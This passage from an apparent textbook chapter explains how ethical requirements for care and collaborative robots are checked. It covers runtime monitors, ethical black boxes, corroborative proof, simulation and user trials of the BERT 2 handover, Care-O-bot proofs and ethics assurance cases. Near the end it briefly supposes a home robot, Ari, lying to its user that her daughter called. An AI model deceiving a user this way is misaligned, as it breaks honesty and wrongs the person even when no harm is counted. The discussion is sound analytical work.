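Unlike a model checker, a monitor works on the actual robot, so it can check behaviour that comes from a neural network as well as from written rules. But it covers only the current run, and it cannot detect a breach of "Ari eventually reminds the user" unless engineers add a deadline, such as ten minutes.

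### Independent monitors and their conflicts

The 2016 edition of BS 8611 suggests an "ethical verification system" that runs independently of the main controller and monitors the ethical outcomes of the robot's actions. A fault in the controller is then less likely to disable the check. The standard also mentions using several such systems in parallel, for example one for privacy and another for environmental effects. These suggestions come from clause 7, which BSI (2023) has since revised.

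Parallel monitors can conflict. If Ari's user is lying still on the bathroom floor, a privacy monitor might forbid Ari to use its camera while a safety monitor requires it to. The 2017 summary of the standard says only that such conflicts have to be managed "somehow".

Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, propose using separate "evidential reasoners" to assess the robot's options, each for one concern, and a single "arbiter" to compare the results and settle conflicts. The reasoners are separate because they need different techniques. For example, a simulator can predict a collision but is poor at predicting whether an action will undermine someone's autonomy.

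The arbiter still needs a rule for comparing concerns. GenEth, a system that learns from ethicists' judgements about particular cases, can supply one. It scores two options on each concern and uses the differences to choose between them. The rule might, for instance, select an option that is much worse for privacy if the alternative is slightly worse for the patient's safety. An arbiter with that rule would turn on the camera in the bathroom.

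This makes the ranking explicit, so people can inspect it, but they still have to agree on it. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that their architecture does not itself solve any of the challenges they describe. The architecture also leaves the final decision to one component, the arbiter, so a fault in it could make every monitor ineffective.

### How SLEEC@run.time works

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* describes a working enforcer, SLEEC@run.time, for the rehabilitation robot and its nine SLEEC rules. It runs in a loop. If a patient stops exercising after six of ten repetitions, the steps are:

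1. **Monitor:** The system collects data from the robot's sensors and converts them into the conditions that the rules mention. A count of six becomes "fewer repetitions than expected".
2. **Analyse:** When a condition changes, the enforcer runs the rules to find out which of them apply.
3. **Plan:** The rules produce a list of obligations, with any delays or deadlines. Here the only obligation is to encourage the patient.
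4. **Execute:** The system translates the obligation into tasks, such as speaking a sentence, and sends them to the robot's own task manager, which puts them ahead of whatever it had planned. The robot changes course only from a stable state, so it would not drop a meal tray to encourage someone.

The rules take the form of an abstract state machine, a formal model made of "if" statements that update a record of the current state. A computer can run this model directly, so engineers can analyse the same model that later controls the robot. They can also state conditions that must always hold, for example that the robot never has to open and close a door at the same time.

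Because the rules are outside the robot's main program, people can add or remove them while the robot is operating by translating the revised rules into a new model and uploading it. A centre with patients who fast during Ramadan could add a mealtime rule without changing the rest of the software, although someone should first check the new set for conflicts.

The paper divides situations into three regions. In the "ethics-respectful" region, no rule applies. In the "ethics-critical" region, a rule applies and the robot can fulfil the resulting obligation. In the "ethics-disregarding" region, the robot's behaviour is unacceptable and it cannot return to acceptable behaviour, perhaps because nobody wrote a rule for the situation.

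These labels are broader than they sound. When a patient has finished all ten repetitions and is resting, the robot is in the ethics-critical region, because the default rule requires it to show the next exercise after a minute. Much of what the system "enforces" is therefore ordinary good service, so a count of its interventions would overstate how often it narrowly avoided a wrong.

### The evaluation of SLEEC@run.time

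In the paper's main experiment, which used 750 test cases with randomly chosen conditions, the system always produced the obligation that the rules required. The tests supplied the conditions directly, without using a robot's cameras or microphones, and did not check whether the rules themselves were correct. The result is good evidence that the software applies its rules faithfully, but no evidence that patients would be treated well.

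The enforcer ran on a workstation connected by Wi-Fi to a small wheeled robot with a modest computer. After conditions changed, the obligation took 76.1 milliseconds on average to reach the robot, and 104 milliseconds at most. Running the rules took 1.68 milliseconds of the average, and handling and passing data took most of the rest. A person walking at normal speed covers about 10 cm in 76 milliseconds, so the delay hardly matters for encouraging a patient, though it would matter more for avoiding a collision.

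In 5,500 further tests on artificial sets of up to 60 rules, the time to run the rules grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses. Rule sets of a realistic size still ran quickly. One about as large as the biggest set the researchers found in earlier work, which has 39 rules for a car, took about 15 milliseconds.

The researchers also demonstrated the rule about interrupted exercise on a humanoid robot made by PAL Robotics. The robot displayed exercises and, when the conditions required it, asked through its screen how to proceed. This shows that the system can control a real robot, but the paper reports no trial with patients and no failure rate. The prototype does not yet implement time limits, which is a serious gap because some rules depend on them. For example, if a patient sleeps through a meal, the robot is supposed to wake the patient gently and alert a nurse if this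 hasn't worked within five minutes.

### Errors in the monitor

A critic could object that a monitor's sensors and rules still need to be verified, because errors in either can make its checks wrong. This objection applies to SLEEC@run.time, which relies on the robot's own perception. If Ari used SLEEC@run.time and mistook a neighbour for a coat on a hook, the controller and the enforcer would both act as if no visitor were there.

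The problem dates back at least to Arkin's original ethical governor, which was for autonomous weapons. Dennis and Fisher quote its developers' "major assumption" that a machine could identify targets accurately in the confusion of war. Their case studies simply supplied the correct information.

An unreliable monitor can still be useful if its mistakes differ from the controller's. Suppose a robot's controller relies on a camera that misses one visitor in 100, and a monitor with a separate microphone also misses one in 100. If the errors are independent, both will miss only one visitor in 10,000. But both could miss someone standing silently in a dark doorway, and the more often that happens, the less the second sensor adds.

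Keeping a robot's reasoning separate from its sensing helps engineers locate errors. It helps less when the errors are in the rules, because a monitor will enforce a bad rule consistently until a person notices.

False alarms are another drawback. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) describes a monitor for a robot arm. A small language model reads a description of the task and estimates the probability that it is unsafe. If a risk score based on that estimate reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead of starting the task.

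On 2,782 test descriptions, the language model missed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable actions (33%) and wrongly flagged 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones (22%). If a robot with these error rates received 10,000 tasks, of which 100 were unsafe, it would stop about 67 of the unsafe tasks and more than 2,100 of the safe ones. Its owners would probably soon switch the monitor off. The model also scores only the wording, so "cut the vegetables" would get the same score whether or not a child's hand was on the chopping board.

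### The ethical black box

When monitoring fails, someone has to find out why. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor readings and the robot's internal state.

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft standard. They explain that they call the box "ethical" because they think it irresponsible to deploy a social robot without one. It can record:

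- movements and short-range sensor readings, by default every two seconds
- camera images, perhaps every ten seconds
- users' commands and the robot's replies, whenever they occur
- the robot's decisions, ideally with reasons.

When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest. Data passes only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour.

The draft makes all operating data optional except times and bookkeeping details, so manufacturers can leave out the robot's decisions and the reasons for them. A recorder could therefore meet the standard and still be useless for explaining why a robot revealed a secret.

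The same project built recorders for the e-puck and another small robot, MIRO, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). It then tested a recorder in a mock accident, which Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. Volunteers played warehouse workers, one of whom, "Paul", wore a powered exoskeleton for lifting boxes. Two investigators who did not know the script interviewed the witnesses and examined the recorder's data, which consisted of 12 values per second.

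The investigators had two accidents to explain. In the first, a colleague fell during a scuffle and accused Paul of using the exoskeleton to push him. The recorder showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested that Paul had not pushed him. However, a fault that day had kept the readings from Paul's muscles out of the record, so the investigators could not be confident. In the second accident, a box fell on Paul. Every value in the record had dropped to zero, and the investigators correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power.

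The recorder was thus more useful for investigating a mechanical failure than for deciding blame. Even complete muscle data might have shown only that Paul tensed his arm, not whether he meant to hurt anyone.

Recording is also becoming a legal duty for some robots. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that this duty now starts in December 2027, and criticises the Act and the official request for a logging standard because each leaves the contents of the logs to be specified in the other. A draft of that standard was open for public comment until August 2026.

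### Monitoring the users

The same instruments can detect misuse. Ari could count how often its user presses "taken" within a second of a reminder, which is too soon for the user to have swallowed anything. RoboTed could record when child-minder mode is running while neither parent's phone is on the home Wi-Fi. Data from thousands of homes would reveal rare misuse that a study of 30 families would probably miss.

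A recorder designed for accidents is not well suited to detecting habits that form over months. Winfield and colleagues recommended that RoboTed keep only its last few hours of data, which is enough to investigate an injury. The data can also be ambiguous. A user who presses "taken" at once may be ignoring the tablet, or may have swallowed it before Ari spoke.

*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) describes a care robot with a rule to tell the care worker if a resident acknowledges a reminder but does not take the medication. Telling the care worker might prevent a dangerous missed dose, but it also means the resident can no longer refuse a tablet privately. A resident who resents this may learn to hide tablets, which would make the robot's records misleading.

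Shim and Arkin's *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* presents a robot designed to watch a patient and carer at the same time. Parkinson's disease can leave patients unable to control their facial expressions, so carers may misread them. The robot looks for signs of trouble, such as a raised voice, and intervenes with words or gestures to protect both people's dignity. According to Ladders, a careers news site, nine older adults who watched the robot liked its purpose but not its critical tone. They asked whether both parties would consent to it, and none wanted it to have authority to judge patients. Nine people are too few to represent older adults, but their question about consent applies to any robot that monitors people in a home, including visitors.

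*Embodied AI* (2025) calls for standards that make black boxes mandatory, but warns that the stored recordings would give data thieves another target. European data protection law also limits how much a manufacturer may keep. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) says an assessor should check for a policy of retaining only necessary records.

Manufacturers can often learn what they need without recordings. To find out whether families use RoboTed as a babysitter, a manufacturer needs only the number of minutes per week that child-minder mode runs without a parent at home. The bear could calculate this number itself and send no sound or pictures. Monitoring is harder to justify when a design change, such as the one-a-day tablet dispenser, would prevent the misuse altogether.

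## Checking one requirement by proof, simulation and user trials

A monitor that relies on a robot's own sensors can repeat the robot's mistakes. Checks made before a robot goes into use have a similar weakness, because an error in a model or a requirement can produce a reassuring result that nobody questions. To find such errors, Webster and colleagues use corroborative verification and validation, in which they check the same requirement by several methods, compare the results and look for the cause of each disagreement.

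Researchers combine proof, simulation and user trials because the methods that cover more situations are less realistic. Each method needs its own version of the system and of the requirement. The table shows these versions for BERT 2, the robot that hands objects to a human co-worker.

| Method | Version of the system | Version of the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | A model of about 300 lines | A formula in temporal logic |
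| Simulation | BERT 2's real control code, a virtual robot, and a virtual head and hand | A short program that checks each run |
| Trials | The physical robot and volunteers | A sentence in English |

A disagreement can have three kinds of cause:

- A model of the system is inaccurate. For example, a simulator may make objects too slippery.
- Someone has translated the requirement badly. A formula might count a handover as successful even if the person then drops the object.
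- A tool has a bug or makes a numerical error.

If results disagree, the team corrects the cause and repeats the checks until the results agree or time or money runs out. The team should build the version for each check separately. If the simulation used the same model as the proof, one modelling error could affect both results, and their agreement would be weak evidence that they are correct.

### The BERT 2 handover

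BERT 2 is a humanoid upper body designed for research on robots working with people, and in this study the shared task was assembling a table. The robot picked up an object, held it out and announced that it was ready. The person then had to look at it, take hold and pull gently, and BERT 2 was supposed to let go only if its sensors detected all three actions in time.

The main requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed in a hypothetical factory, or at least 60% in a research laboratory. Webster and colleagues compared success rates because two models can both pass a yes-or-no test and still differ in important ways.

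The researchers began with proof and simulation, which cost less than user trials. They had no data on the sensors, so they assumed each one gave a correct reading 95% of the time. They also assumed that the person always looked, gripped and pulled correctly. Under these assumptions, PRISM, the model checker that calculates probabilities, gave a success rate of 99.9995%.

The rate was so high because the modelled robot could keep taking readings for up to 100 seconds. If the readings are independent, all three sensors are right in each round with probability 0.95³, or about 86%. The chance of six unsuccessful rounds in a row is about one in 120,000.

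In the simulation, 80 of 100 handovers succeeded. The virtual robot sometimes dropped the object before the person could take it, a possibility the formal model did not include. The checking program did not cover it either, because it started only after the sensors had given positive readings. Webster and colleagues rewrote the program to start when the robot grasped the object.

In tests, the physical robot picked up and carried the object 100 times and dropped it three times. The simulation had greatly overestimated how often the robot would drop things, and the proof had not accounted for drops.

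Ten volunteers then attempted ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. Recordings showed what had caused the 12 failures:

- In seven, the volunteer pulled too gently for the robot to detect.
- In three, the motion-tracking system briefly lost the object and placed it somewhere else, so the volunteer's hand no longer seemed to be on it.
- In two, the robot dropped the object.

It is hard to blame the volunteers for pulling gently, because the designers wanted a gentle pull. The robot's threshold for detecting a pull didn't match how some people carried out that instruction.

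### Revising the simulation and the proof

Webster and colleagues used the trial results to correct the simulator. They gave the virtual object and robot more realistic physical properties, made the tracking system lose the object in 3.1% of readings, and lowered the weakest simulated pull from 5 newtons to 1. They arrived at 1 newton by adjusting the value until pulls went undetected about as often as in the trials. In the revised simulation, 439 of 500 handovers succeeded (87.8%).

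One of the 500 runs failed for a new reason. The robot's motion-planning software did not respond in time, and the control program crashed because it had no way to handle the error. A fault that occurs in one of every 500 runs has an 82% chance of not appearing in 100 trials, so its absence from the volunteers' trials is unsurprising. The crash may have come from the load on the computer running the simulation, and might never happen on the physical robot. Webster and colleagues sensibly included it in the formal model anyway.

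To correct the formal model, the researchers first replaced its assumed sensor error rates with those from the trials, which left the success rate at 99.9995%. The trials had measured how often a sensor failed during a whole handover, but the model applied this rate to each reading and then let the sensor try again. When the researchers allowed each sensor only one reading per handover, the success rate fell to 90.0%. Adding a 2% chance of dropping the object reduced it to 88.2%, and adding the crash reduced it to 88.0%.

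| Check | Successful handovers |
|---|---|
| First proof | 99.9995% |
| First simulation | 80 of 100 |
| Trials with volunteers | 88 of 100 |
| Revised simulation | 439 of 500 (87.8%) |
| Revised proof | 88.0% |

All three methods now indicated that BERT 2 was reliable enough for the laboratory but not for the factory.

### The requirement that nobody tested

Webster and colleagues also checked seven other requirements, without trying to resolve the disagreements. For each requirement, the table gives the number of failures in the trials and in the simulation, and the probability that the formal model meets it.

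| Requirement | Trials | Revised simulation | Revised proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Keep hold if the person is not ready | Never tested | 0 in 53 | 100% |
| 3. Hand over if the person is ready | 10 in 98 | 0 in 446 | 88.0% |
| 4. Reach a decision within a time limit | 0 in 93 | 1 in 500 | 100% |
| 5. Always release, refuse or time out | 0 in 93 | 1 in 500 | 99.8% |
| 6. Do not close the hand when the person is too close | 0 in 25 | 0 in 500 | Not modelled |
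| 7. Start at restricted speed | 20 in 98 | 63 in 500 | Not modelled |
| 8. Keep the hand below 250 mm/s within 10 cm of the person | 0 in 90 | Never tested | Not modelled |

The paper's text reports 78 failures of Requirement 7 in the trials, but its results table lists 78 passes and 20 failures. By either count, BERT 2 had a real fault. It sometimes moved too fast when returning to its starting position, and Webster and colleagues recommend adding a speed limit.

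The trials never tested Requirement 2, because the volunteers were ready every time. This is a serious gap, since a robot that breaks this requirement could drop an object on someone who is not holding it.

The other two methods don't fill the gap, although they appear to. The simulation's checking program treated a person as "ready" when the sensors gave positive readings. The virtual person always behaved correctly, so the 53 "not ready" cases must have been sensor errors. That number equals the total of the 32 undetected pulls and 21 tracking errors in the same simulation. In those cases, the robot kept hold of the object when it should have let go.

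The modelled person in the proof also looked, gripped and pulled correctly every time. Webster and colleagues gave the sensors a zero chance of wrongly detecting one of these actions because they had seen no such error in the trials. But the trials could not have produced one, since every volunteer performed all three actions. The 100% in the table therefore provides almost no evidence about a person who reaches for the object and then looks away.

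The definition of "ready" also explains the different results for Requirement 3. In the trials, observers judged whether the volunteer was ready and counted ten failures. The simulation recorded none, because its definition of "ready" excluded anyone whose pull went undetected.

### How much weight the agreement can bear

Much of the final agreement on the success rate was inevitable. Webster and colleagues tuned the simulator to reproduce the failures from the trials, and put the failure rates directly into the formal model. The probability that PRISM calculated is the product of the chances that the robot avoids each kind of failure:

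0.929 (pull detected) × 0.969 (hand located) × 0.98 (object not dropped) × 0.998 (no crash) ≈ 0.880

Three of these four numbers come from the volunteers' 100 handovers, so the product was bound to be close to 88%. A better test would use the revised models to predict something new, such as the success rate with a more sensitive pull detector, and then check the prediction in new trials.

Webster and colleagues summarise the three results as 87.9% ± 0.1%. The ±0.1% describes how close the results are to one another, but the true success rate is much less certain. With 88 successes in 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 80% to 93%. The whole interval lies above 60% and below 95%, so it still supports both conclusions.

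The interval was calculated as if the 100 handovers were independent, but each volunteer did ten. Individual volunteers had between six and ten successes. If some people consistently pull more gently than others, 100 handovers by ten volunteers provide less information than 100 handovers by different people, and the interval should be wider.

Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the trials alone would have given a similar success rate. The comparison was more useful for finding errors. It led them to notice dropped objects, a misapplied sensor rate and a crash, each of which suggested something to fix in the robot or in a model.

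The researchers call their trials user validation, but the volunteers' behaviour was mostly settled in advance. Eight of the ten had experience of robotics. The researchers gave all of them clear instructions, had them practise until they had succeeded three times in a row, and told them to try to succeed. The trials therefore did not test whether users would cooperate, only whether BERT 2 works when they do.

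The practice runs give more information about how people use the robot. Seven of the ten volunteers failed at least once before succeeding three times in a row. The robot may have caused some of those failures, but a team studying use would want to know what mistakes people made before anyone corrected them.

### Applying the method to ethical requirements

BERT 2's requirements concern safety and function, but the same method could test some ethical ones. Suppose Ari, the home assistant robot, must not name a medicine while a visitor is within earshot. A proof might show that Ari never does so when it believes a visitor is nearby. In a simulation, Ari might name a medicine while a neighbour stands in the hall, because its software counts only visitors in the same room. In a trial, an actor playing the neighbour might hear Ari through an open window. Comparing the results would show that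 "earshot" was poorly defined, much as the BERT 2 results showed that "ready" had two meanings.

This works because all three methods can check whether a visitor could hear the name of the medicine. It would not work for a requirement that Ari must not humiliate its user. Webster and colleagues note that subjective requirements, such as user satisfaction, are difficult to express in a programming language. A simulated user would feel humiliated only when a programmer had decided they should, so the simulation would just reflect the programmer's opinion. Only real people could supply the evidence, and proof and simulation could not corroborate it.

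An average success rate can also hide unfairness. All ten volunteers confirmed that they had no physical disability that would affect the task, yet the most common failure was a pull too weak to detect. People with arthritis or weak hands might fail far more than 12% of the time. To check an ethical requirement that the robot serve them equally well, testers would need separate results for them, even if all the methods agreed on the average.

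Agreement between methods also cannot establish which failure rate is acceptable. Webster and colleagues based the 95% threshold on an estimate of acceptable productivity. The people affected would have to decide how often Ari may reveal a diagnosis, and they might reasonably decide that it must never do so.

### A proof based on a resident's daily life

The BERT 2 model includes a probability that the person loses interest and turns away, which Webster and colleagues set to zero. If a study of untrained people found that 10% of them turned away before the robot let go, engineers could add this to the model, and the predicted success rate would fall to about 79%. To avoid repeating the mistake with the sensors, they would first have to convert the 10% to a probability per time step, because the model applies it at every time step and not once per handover.

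Few proofs use evidence about people in this way. *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) notes that most formal verification in robotics concerns the robot itself and its internal structure.

An exception is the work on Care-O-bot, the "robot butler" in the University of Hertfordshire's sensor-equipped house. Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2016), in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, turned the robot's 31 default rules into a model and proved four properties:

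- If the person tells Care-O-bot to go to the kitchen, it eventually goes there.
- If the person tells it to go to the sofa, it eventually goes there.
- If someone has been on the sofa for an hour with the television on, and Care-O-bot has not yet offered to watch with them, it eventually comes over and offers.
- At 5 pm, it comes to believe that the person's medicine is due.

The model of the person was very simple. Every hour from noon to 9 pm, the person chose one of six options, such as moving to the kitchen, sending the robot to the living room or doing nothing.

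To make the model more realistic, the researchers used a record of someone living in the house for about four and a half days. The house's sensors detected events such as a door opening or a kettle switching on, and software turned these into a log of 569 entries, each marking the start or end of an activity. The researchers then used the log to build three new models of the person.

One model exactly replayed only the first 21 hours of the log, because the full log was too large for the model checker. Events happened in a fixed order, so this was closer to checking a single simulation than to a normal proof. But engineers could look up what the physical Care-O-bot did in those hours and see whether the model was right.

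Another model let the person choose activities in any order from a set of 26, of which 22 came from the log. The last model allowed activities to overlap, because the resident had often done several things at once, such as sitting at the dining table, eating and taking medicine. These overlaps produced 133 combinations. The table shows how the work of proving the kitchen property grew.

| Model of the person | States checked | Time |
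|---|---|---|
| Original, six options | 302,160 | 9.9 seconds |
| First 21 hours of the log, replayed | 114,501 | 8.4 seconds |
| 26 activities in any order | 1,122,836 | 107 seconds |
| 133 combinations of activities | 4,470,619 | 872 seconds |

All four properties held in every model. This may mean that Care-O-bot's rules are robust, or that the properties depend little on what the person is doing. A property that depends more on the person's activities, such as never entering the bathroom while someone is using it, would make better use of the log.

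In a proof of this kind, the model checker explores every choice the person could make, however unlikely, so an activity the resident did once counts as much as one they did every day. It therefore matters less that the sample is too small to give reliable frequencies. But the model leaves out activities that never occurred, and four and a half days with one resident are unlikely to include a fall, an illness or a quarrel.

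The log is also partly guesswork. The software recorded the resident as asleep if they were in bed and had turned the bedroom lamp off at least five seconds earlier, so it would count someone lying awake in the dark as asleep. The proofs assume all the sensors are accurate.

The model still assumes some cooperation, because the person always accepts the offer to watch television together. The medicine property covers only the robot's belief that a dose is due, not whether the person takes it. Gathering the evidence also creates an ethical hazard, because the log shows when the resident went to bed and used the toilet.

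Researchers have continued to apply formal verification to life at home. *A Personalised Formal Verification Framework for Monitoring Activities of Daily Living* (2025) concerns older adults who live independently.

### Operators who deviate at random

Another way to represent unexpected behaviour is to give it a probability. *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* (2016) models a home robot that must serve a person within a time limit, avoid colliding with them and keep its battery charged. The model represents the person's erratic behaviour as random movement around a grid that stands for the floor.

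Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, studied a factory cell in which an operator works with a robot arm and a spot welder. They wanted software that responds to hazards, for example by stopping the welder and telling the operator to leave. Their method generates many possible controllers, scores them on qualities such as risk, productivity and nuisance to the operator, and uses PRISM to select and check one.

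Their model includes human error and sensor failure. The operator has a 10% chance of entering the cell despite knowing that the robot and welder are active. The sensor has a 5% chance of missing the operator, and an undetected hazard has a 20% chance of causing an accident. If these events are independent, the chance that all three happen on one occasion is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2, or one in 1,000.

Gleirscher and Calinescu built seven versions of the model, with up to seven hazards and accidents, and calculated the chance of returning from a hazardous state to safety without an accident. This chance depended heavily on the choice of goal. When they selected for effective use of the safety controller, it was 100% from every hazardous state in six of the seven versions. When they selected for productivity, it was zero from at least one hazardous state in four versions.

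These figures depend on more than the controllers, because the search also settles some choices that the model leaves to the operator and the machines. A good figure may therefore partly reflect convenient behaviour by the operator. Gleirscher and Calinescu acknowledge that a high chance of avoiding accidents does not alone show that the controller is effective.

They also had to guess the probabilities because they could not collect data from the factory. Their model excludes malicious operators. In their guide for engineers, *Verification of deciding requirements*, Gleirscher and Calinescu also assume "no outrageous or miraculous operator behaviour".

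Random deviation is a reasonable model of slips, such as pressing the wrong button, but it suits habits and shortcuts less well. If an operator always entered the cell from an angle that the sensor does not cover, the chance of an accident on each entry would rise from one in 1,000 to one in 50. Drivers who wedged an orange into the steering wheel also did so deliberately. A team that wants to include misuse in a proof therefore has to study why and when it happens, as well as how often.

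Engineers could avoid probabilities by setting the model checker to select the most harmful human action at every step. A proof on this basis would cover deliberate misuse as well as accidents. But if the modelled person can do anything, some sequence of actions usually leads to injury, so hardly any robot would pass. Someone has to decide which human behaviour to exclude, which is much the same judgement as deciding which misuse is reasonably foreseeable.

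In *Verified synthesis of optimal safety controllers for human-robot collaboration* (2022), Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues later turned verified controllers into working code and tested them in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the factory cell. They reused properties from the proof as tests. Their work is close to the corroborative approach but lacks trials with people, partly because the pandemic restricted access to the physical equipment.

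User trials could replace the guesses. Suppose a check of Ari's software shows that it wrongly repeats one medication reminder in 500, and in a trial, three of 60 people take a second tablet when this happens. With one reminder a day, and if each repetition is independent, about 3.6% of users would take a double dose at least once in a year. But three in 60 is consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 14%, so the yearly figure could be below 1% or nearly 10%. A more detailed proof would not narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes from testing only 60 people.

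## Building an overall case that a robot is ethically acceptable

Even an exact figure for double doses would not show that Ari is ethically acceptable, because visitors might also overhear a diagnosis and care workers might lose hours when a council buys robots. Assessing these risks requires other kinds of evidence, and someone has to consider all the evidence together before deciding whether to use the robot.

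Engineers often use an assurance case to show that a system is safe. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) explains that Britain's offshore industry formally adopted such cases after the public inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform explosion. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) cites a review of 82 works which found that assurance cases were most common in transport, energy, medicine and the military. Researchers have since begun to use them for ethics.

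### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case has a main claim, sub-claims that together support it, and evidence for each sub-claim. It also includes its assumptions, and a good one includes reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. New information can always overturn the support for a claim. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which the University of York developed in the 1990s from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of informal argument.

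Suppose the main claim is that Ari's medication reminder is ethically acceptable for people over 70 who live alone and do not have dementia. The table sets out a small case for this claim, using invented evidence and the six kinds of check listed in BS 8611.

| Sub-claim | Kind of check | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requirements are the right ones | Expert guidance | A pharmacist and a psychologist reviewed them | Both may have missed the same hazard |
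| Ari's software meets the requirements | Software verification | A proof covers Ari's decisions, and tests measure how often it fails to notice visitors | The tests took place in good light |
| People use the reminder as intended | User validation | None of 60 participants took a second tablet | Nobody had relied on Ari for a year |
| The law allows it | Legal assessment | A lawyer reviewed how Ari films visitors and stores medical data | The law may change |
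| Its effects on other people are acceptable | Economic and social assessment | Care visits did not fall in a pilot area | A council may cut visits later |
| Ari meets the standards that apply to it | Compliance tests | Ari passed tests against BS EN ISO 13482 | The standard does not cover ethical issues |

The case also assumes that each user's tablets are all in the box Ari knows about. If a user keeps some in a handbag, both the software results and the trial results may no longer apply.

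When proof, simulation and trials all address the same requirement, a strong result from one method can partly make up for a weak result from another. The main claim needs all six sub-claims, however, so strong evidence for one can't make up for weak evidence for another. For example, a flawless proof doesn't make an unlawful recording lawful. If assessors are 95% sure of each sub-claim and the doubts are independent, they should be only about 74% sure that all six are true.

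### Where each kind of check carries weight

Expert guidance matters most for the requirements and for questions that would be too dangerous to test. No ethics committee would let researchers test a double dose of a heart drug on people, but a pharmacist can say what it would do. The pharmacist's opinion is much weaker evidence of how many users would take the second tablet, which is a question for user validation.

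Legal assessment is mainly useful for ruling out behaviour. If the law forbids Ari to store visitors' faces, doing so is unacceptable however much it would benefit the user. But a lawyer's approval is only weak evidence that a robot is ethical, because the law permits plenty of unkind behaviour. For example, it might allow Ari to mention a paid companionship service whenever its user seemed lonely.

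Economic and social assessment covers people who never use the robot. A trial with 60 users would not reveal that a council had cut care visits because it expected Ari to replace them. RAIN notes that assessing economic, social and legal effects requires wider expertise than user validation or software verification does. It also recommends repeating the ethical analysis whenever the robot's task, users, operators, software or hardware changes.

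Compliance tests are the easiest to interpret because a standard sets the pass mark in advance. For Ari, they would mostly concern physical injury, which is still part of an ethical case. Passing them lets assessors spend more time on harms that no standard measures.

The tools that produce the evidence can also be wrong. RAIN gives the example of a simulator that models friction incorrectly, and recommends asking how much a tool's failure would affect the assurance of the whole system. A team could tolerate a fairly untested tool if little depended on it, but if Ari's claim about visitors depended entirely on one simulator, the team would need to check the simulator too.

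### An illustrative bound on harm

A simple inequality can show how software faults, misuse and bad requirements contribute to the total risk. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published method.

Consider one user over one year. Let S mean that the software departs from its specification at some point, and U that the user departs from the intended use. Any harm must occur in a year with S, a year with U, or a year with neither, so:

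P(harm) ≤ P(S) + P(U) + P(harm, given neither S nor U)

This is true even if software faults and misuse tend to occur together. A year with both counts twice, which can make the total too high but never too low.

| | P(S) | P(U) | P(harm, given neither) | Upper bound on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.061 |
| Software ten times as reliable | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0601 |
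| Half as much misuse | 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.01 | 0.036 |

With these numbers, making the software ten times as reliable hardly changes the bound, while halving misuse cuts it by about 40%. Even with perfect software and perfect use, the bound would still be 0.01 because of faults in the specification, which only a review of the requirements could reduce.

The bound can also mislead because it counts every departure as harmful. Suppose every software fault hurts someone but only one case of misuse in 100 does. Software faults would then contribute 0.001 to the actual risk and misuse only 0.0005, so the software would deserve more attention. A team therefore needs to know how often each kind of departure happens and how often it leads to harm.

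### Harms that resist counting

The inequality only makes sense if harm is an event that either happens or does not. A double dose is such an event, but nobody could say on which day a user's gradual loss of confidence in her own feelings became a harm. The inequality also gives a moment of embarrassment the same weight as a fatal overdose. Assessors could weight them differently, but people would disagree about the weights.

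Porter and colleagues describe how to measure non-physical harm and how much risk people should have to tolerate as open research problems. Assessors may also lack a baseline. If nobody recorded how lonely Ari's users were before it arrived, it is hard to tell whether Ari made them lonelier.

The total leaves out unknown hazards. Fisher and colleagues observe that regulators often assume a finite, unchanging list of hazards that engineers can identify in advance. They doubt this assumption holds for complex environments or for systems that learn, and they expect that robots with healthcare and social duties in the home will need better regulation.

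Some wrongs may involve no harm. Suppose Ari tells a user that her daughter called when she did not, and the user is comforted and never finds out. A count of harms would not include this lie, but many people would say that Ari had wronged the user. Assessors need a way to consider such objections that does not depend on adding up probabilities.

### The principles-based ethics assurance argument

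Porter and colleagues offer a template for such a case, which they call PRAISE. Its main claim is that using a system for its intended purpose in its intended context will be ethically acceptable. They define "ethically acceptable" to mean that the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system.

"Reasonably" is used here in the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's sense. An objection is reasonable if the person making it wants an arrangement that others with the same aim could accept, and not just their own advantage. A robot can therefore be acceptable even if somebody objects to it, and unacceptable even if most people want it.

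The template uses four principles from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding unjustified harm, respecting autonomy, and justice. A fifth, transparency, supports the others by making sure that people have the information they need to judge each claim. A team would work through it as follows:

1. List the benefits for each affected group, with their likelihood and importance.
2. List the risks that remain for each group after mitigation.
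3. List the limits on the autonomy of people in direct contact with the system. The team asks whether the system manipulates or deceives them, whether it responds to considerations they would endorse, and whether they can consent to it and stop it.
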